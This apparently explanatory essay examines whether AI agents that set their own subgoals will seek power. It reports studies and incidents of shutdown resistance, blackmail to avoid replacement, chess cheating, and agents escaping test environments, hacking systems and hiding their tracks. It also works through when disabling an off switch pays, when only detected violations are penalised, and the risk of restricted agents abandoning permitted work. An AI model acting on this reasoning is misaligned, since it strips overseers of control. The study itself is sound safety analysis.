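That last argument holds only if the agent has learned when to use its freedom, as the essay acknowledges. GPT-4o could in principle have followed the Agentless steps when it ran in SWE-agent, but it did much worse there than in Agentless. The reversal with o3-mini suggests that better models are more likely to meet this condition. But GPT-4.1 did better in TDFlow's fixed order than as a free agent, so extra freedom doesn't always help a fairly capable model.

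Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes that people could meet most of their needs with AI services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources. A service can take actions as well as give advice, so it can avoid some of the delays Gwern describes. Drexler doesn't dismiss the risks from agents. A comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

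The two positions are partly compatible, because a bounded job can still require self-generated subgoals. A service that repairs any bug in an online shop has a narrow purpose, but it might set itself dozens of subgoals while finding out why an invoice shows the wrong date. Drexler's model limits each service's purpose and resources, but not necessarily how it does the job.

Dividing a large project among the services is harder. If people do it, they have to plan the project and revise the plan when something goes wrong. If another service does it, that service chooses subgoals for all the others. Bounded services could still be safer than a single unrestricted agent, but they wouldn't show that a large project can be completed without self-generated subgoals.

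### When is each cost small?

A fixed workflow takes little effort per case when the same steps suit many cases. *Lean4Agent* (2026) contrasts repairing software, where a model has to do much of the exploring itself, with answering questions about AI research papers, where a detailed workflow helps by guiding the model through reading, finding evidence and answering. People can write that workflow once and use it for hundreds of papers. For a one-off job, such as moving an old family business's records to a new system, writing the workflow may take longer than doing the work.

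When people or fixed programs set the subgoals for repairs with a clear definition of success, the results may be as good as or better than those of an agent that sets its own, as they were with TDFlow. The labour is small in these cases only if the tests already exist or are quick to write.

Requiring approval for a plan has little downside when the work is slow and mistakes are expensive. A ten-minute review hardly delays a building project that lasts months, but it would make automated share trading useless. Having an overseer judge each step also has little downside when good steps are easy to recognise in advance, such as writing a test that clearly covers an important case. The downside is greater when the best step looks like a mistake, because the overseer may reject it.

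Both drawbacks are large for jobs like METR's long debugging tasks, because people would have to do much of the debugging themselves before they could write the right steps.

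## Does forming subgoals lead agents to goals nobody wanted?

An agent that sets its own subgoals can save people a lot of work, but it may also aim at things that nobody wanted. An agent repairing an online shop's invoices might need one settings file and decide to get administrator access to the whole system. Some researchers expect this to be part of a general pattern. Their argument runs as follows:

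1. To do long tasks well, an agent has to form subgoals.
2. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation or gaining control of resources, help with almost any goal.
3. A capable agent will work this out and adopt those subgoals.
4. So capable agents will tend to seek control, whatever task people give them.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same few subgoals. OpenAI Five shows that an agent can do some long tasks without a component for setting subgoals, although its network may have formed some anyway. This idea can still apply to any agent that forms subgoals.

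### Hinton's robots and Omohundro's chess player

Geoffrey Hinton at first presented the danger as something a bad actor might cause. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin decides to let robots create their own subgoals, and the robots conclude that they need more power (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he described the danger without a bad actor, saying that smart AI systems would "very quickly develop two subgoals", to stay alive and to get more control (Fortune, 2025).

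The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument much earlier. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his Self-Aware Systems site, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both. It might also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less.

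The robot in this example has no survival instinct and no liking for money. It protects itself only because it predicts that it can't play chess if it no longer exists. The argument is therefore hard to dismiss on the grounds that machines lack human drives. But the argument assumes that the robot cares only about chess, and that it has enough time and freedom for these projects to help it at chess.

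### When does staying in operation pay?

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each hour that someone will switch an agent off, and that nothing else can stop it from finishing its job. Its chance of finishing a job of T hours is then

P(success) = 0.999^T

An agent that leaves its off switch alone has a 99.9% chance of finishing a one-hour job and about a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-hour job. Suppose that if it disabled the switch, there would be a 5% chance that people would notice and end the job. It would then have a 95% chance of finishing a job of any length. An agent that cares only about finishing would therefore disable the switch only for jobs longer than about 51 hours.

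Gathering resources works the same way. If the chess robot must spend 100 hours earning money for a computer that cuts its remaining work by 10%, buying the computer saves time only when more than 1,000 hours of work remain.

The claim that control helps with almost any goal is too strong for small jobs. An agent that has to translate one letter gains little from money or from running for longer, and has no use for either once it has finished. Eric Drexler's bounded services would likewise gain little from control. The claim is more plausible for an open-ended job such as "keep the shop running", which more money and access would nearly always make easier.

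Giving an agent short jobs doesn't remove its incentive to resist shutdown if it expects to be shut down before it finishes. If a job takes two minutes and the agent is told it will be shut down in one, it has a reason to resist. An agent might also learn to protect itself on long jobs and then do so out of habit on short ones.

### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, makes a related claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says an AI system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This behavioural definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the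 pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares argues that wanting in this sense is more or less the same thing as succeeding at long tasks. Plans for long tasks keep going wrong, so an agent succeeds only if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same target. The agent that traced the invoice bug to a settings file did this on a small scale.

He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that an agent may pursue a different target from the one people trained it on, which is more worrying. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but gave them desires for food, warmth and friendship that usually led to descendants. The invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. If an agent has learned to get around every obstacle to an unintended target, it would treat a person trying to switch it off as another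 obstacle.

Critics object that the argument uses two meanings of "want". A language model asked for a train timetable will look for ways around a broken website, so it wants the timetable in Soares's sense. But if the next user asks for a poem, it wants the poem, so people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The danger comes from wants that last from one task to the next, or that people can't see or change.

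Progress since 2023 supports both sides to some extent. Models now complete far longer tasks than they could when Soares wrote, and they do so by working around obstacles, as he expected. But METR's agents mostly seem to take their targets from the task description, so their success doesn't show that they also have a lasting aim of their own.

According to a later review of Soares's essay, someone worried about AI is relieved that models don't pursue long-term goals by themselves, while an investor who wants an AI to run a company sees this as a fault to correct. Correcting it would remove the reason for relief. The reviewer nevertheless sees three possible ways to avoid this problem. An agent might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its wish to finish the job. It might pursue the job in a way that never makes betraying people look attractive. Or people could decide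 not to build agents that pursue long-term goals on their own.

### Planning for someone else's goal

A navigation app takes a starting point and a destination from its user and returns a route. In principle, a general planner could similarly take any goal from its user, along with a description of any situation, and recommend an action. Other systems could supply the information and carry out the action.

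People can plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle the house. Companies also separate planning from execution, as when a firm hires consultants to plan a reorganisation that its own staff will carry out.

Nobody can write a complete plan for a long task in advance. If a research project involves 20 experiments with two possible results each, a plan that covers every case has 2^20 branches, or about a million. After a surprising result, the researchers may also need to rethink the problem in ways the plan doesn't cover. The planner therefore has to keep running as results come in, which makes it look much like an agent.

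An agent that forms subgoals need not have the final outcome as its goal. For example, someone can ask it what to do next after every experiment, and it may have learned only to give answers that people judge to be good. Training with step-by-step approval, as in MONA, aims to produce such an agent, though it may reduce performance somewhat.

A separate planner also doesn't remove instrumental convergence. If a user asks how to keep a shop running for ten years, the best plan may include gaining a lot of money and access. The planner would recommend these steps even if it had no goals of its own. Unlike an agent that acts on its plan at once, a planner gives a person the chance to reject the plan, but this only helps if the person reads it carefully. Developers might also be unable to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals, which could bias its advice.

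### Why a means should give way

Someone who wants cocoa powder only to bake a cake will not wreck the oven to get it, because the cocoa would then be useless to them. The subgoal "get cocoa" therefore comes with unstated limits, such as leaving the oven working, not breaking the eggs, and keeping enough money for milk. Someone who wanted cocoa for its own sake would not have these reasons to be careful.

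A cook's subgoals have broader limits in a restaurant kitchen, because the cook doesn't know what the next customers will order or what the other cooks will need. A cook who cares about the restaurant's success will therefore leave the counter clear and put the eggs back where others can find them. Clean plates and counter space help with almost every dish, just as money helps with almost every goal, but it makes sense to keep them available to everyone because all the cooks share the same goal.

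An agent that treats staying in operation purely as a means should give it up when stopping serves its final goal better. This is a good objection to inferring that an agent will seize control because control would help it. Some alignment researchers hope to go further and build agents in which every goal works like a subgoal, so that the agents would try not to get in anyone's way.

However, the limits protect only what the final goal requires. They give the cook no reason to be considerate to a taxi driver in another city. An agent whose final goal is "help the shop's owners" can serve that goal by letting them switch it off, but one whose final goal is "fix this bug" fails if it is switched off before fixing it.

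The limits can also get lost when one part of a system passes a subgoal to another. HIRO, for example, rewards its worker only for reaching the subgoal it is given. An agent with a separate worker therefore needs a way to pass on the reasons for a subgoal, or at least the limits that follow from them.

Rewards can turn a means into an end in a similar way. Suppose designers give a kitchen robot 1 point for a cake and, as encouragement, 0.01 points for each packet of cocoa it buys. A robot that buys 1,000 packets earns 10 points from cocoa alone, so training favours hoarding over baking. The designers valued cocoa only as an ingredient, but the robot earns points for buying it whether or not it bakes.

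### Must an agent protect its goals?

Many versions of the argument include another subgoal: keeping one's present goals. On this reasoning, the chess robot should resist having its goal changed to playing draughts, because it would then win fewer games of chess.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects this reasoning. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires. Once the robot has switched to draughts, it no longer has the chess goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. The paper concludes that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational about means.

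This doesn't affect most of Omohundro's example, since the robot still has a reason to get more computing power as long as it wants to play chess. It also concerns what rationality requires, which may differ from what training produces. An agent that dropped its goal halfway through a long task would earn no reward for finishing, so training will tend to favour agents that keep going.

### What happened when models faced a shutdown

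Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested the most familiar prediction, that agents will resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. In some versions of the test, they did so up to 97% of the time.

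The rate depended heavily on the prompt, including how clearly it told the model to allow the shutdown and how much it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Strangely, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it came in the system prompt, where developers put their standing orders, than from the user.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the problems, which it took to be its main job. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting shutdown.

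Their explanation counts against the idea that these models valued their own survival. But it fits the argument about subgoals quite well, because a model that stays on to finish its problems is treating survival as a means. The result also suggests that a model drops this subgoal once it is told clearly what people want, as we would expect if survival were only a means. The subgoal could still cause problems in tasks where nobody thinks to add the extra sentence.

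Clear instructions were less effective in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), for which Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Telling models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. According to Digital Watch, Hinton mentions this kind of blackmail when explaining why he disagrees with Yann LeCun, a more optimistic AI pioneer.

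The researchers designed this scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% rate is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work. Models may also have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. In one version, Claude first considered whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those where its output described it as a test. This is some evidence against the story explanation, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

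Agents can also form unwanted subgoals that have nothing to do with survival. Fortune describes a 2025 study in which AI systems cheated at chess, in some cases by tampering with the game's files. Omohundro's robot looked for books and tutors, but these systems broke rules that their designers wanted them to follow.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). *Godfather of AI* (Egan, CNN) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which leading models left their test environments and broke into other systems. Hinton told reporters he expects these systems to develop "more and more complex intentions" and become more able to escape control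 as they get smarter.

These incidents show that agents can take harmful steps outside a staged test, but they are weaker evidence that agents seek control in general. If the agents broke in because access helped with an assigned task, the break-in was a subgoal of the kind the argument predicts, and hiding it would have protected the task from interruption. But training might have rewarded break-ins directly, or the agents might have copied human hackers, who usually cover their tracks.

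Researchers could vary the task to help separate these explanations. An agent that seeks access as a means should do so more often when the access is useful and stop when it isn't. An agent that keeps gathering access after its task is complete has either a habit or a further goal. The language model that sometimes picked up a useless key is a harmless example of why this comparison is needed.

### Rules about which subgoals are allowed

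Developers could try to forbid certain subgoals and leave the agent free to choose any others. The bug-fixing agent could still decide to look for the settings file. If it lacked permission to open the file, it could ask for access or report that it was stuck, but it couldn't look for another way to open it.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure, Reuters reports. They also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

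The draft is not yet evidence that such rules work. Microsoft hasn't used it in training and plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models from 2027 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Anthropic already trains its Claude models on a written constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour than on lists of rules, but it generally puts not undermining human oversight first when aims conflict.

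A useful response to the argument is to count a violation as a failure. In the 1,000-hour example, disabling the off switch raised the chance of success from 37% to 95%. If disabling it counts as failure, doing so reduces the chance of success to zero, and the agent has no reason to do it. The agent can still plan as well as before, but breaking the rules to gain control no longer helps it reach its goal.

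This works only if the agent adopts the rule. Training can penalise only the violations that people or monitors detect, so the agent may instead learn that only *detected* violations count as failures. In that case, disabling the switch is still its better option in the 1,000-hour example unless the chance of detection is above 63%. A rule can also be hard to apply. It is normal office work to ask for one password but not to collect every password in the company, and nobody can list all the cases in between.

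### What would such rules cost?

In November 2025, Microsoft said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). Microsoft therefore expects to give up some capability, but its statement of priorities doesn't show how many tasks a model would fail because of the rules.

Comparing scores before and after a restriction could exaggerate how much useful performance is lost. Suppose an unrestricted agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by breaking a rule, and a restricted version completes 68, all properly. The score falls by 12, but the number of tasks completed properly falls only from 70 to 68. Similarly, in MONA's coding test, the restricted model earned less reward but wrote better code.

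The rules might reduce performance more on tasks where permitted and forbidden steps look alike. An agent that has learned never to work around a restriction might give up when it meets a broken link, or ask for permission so often that people stop reading its requests. To measure this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the rules and one without, and test both on long tasks that have a permitted solution and a tempting forbidden one. They would need to count the tasks that the restricted copy abandoned unnecessarily as well as the violations it avoided.
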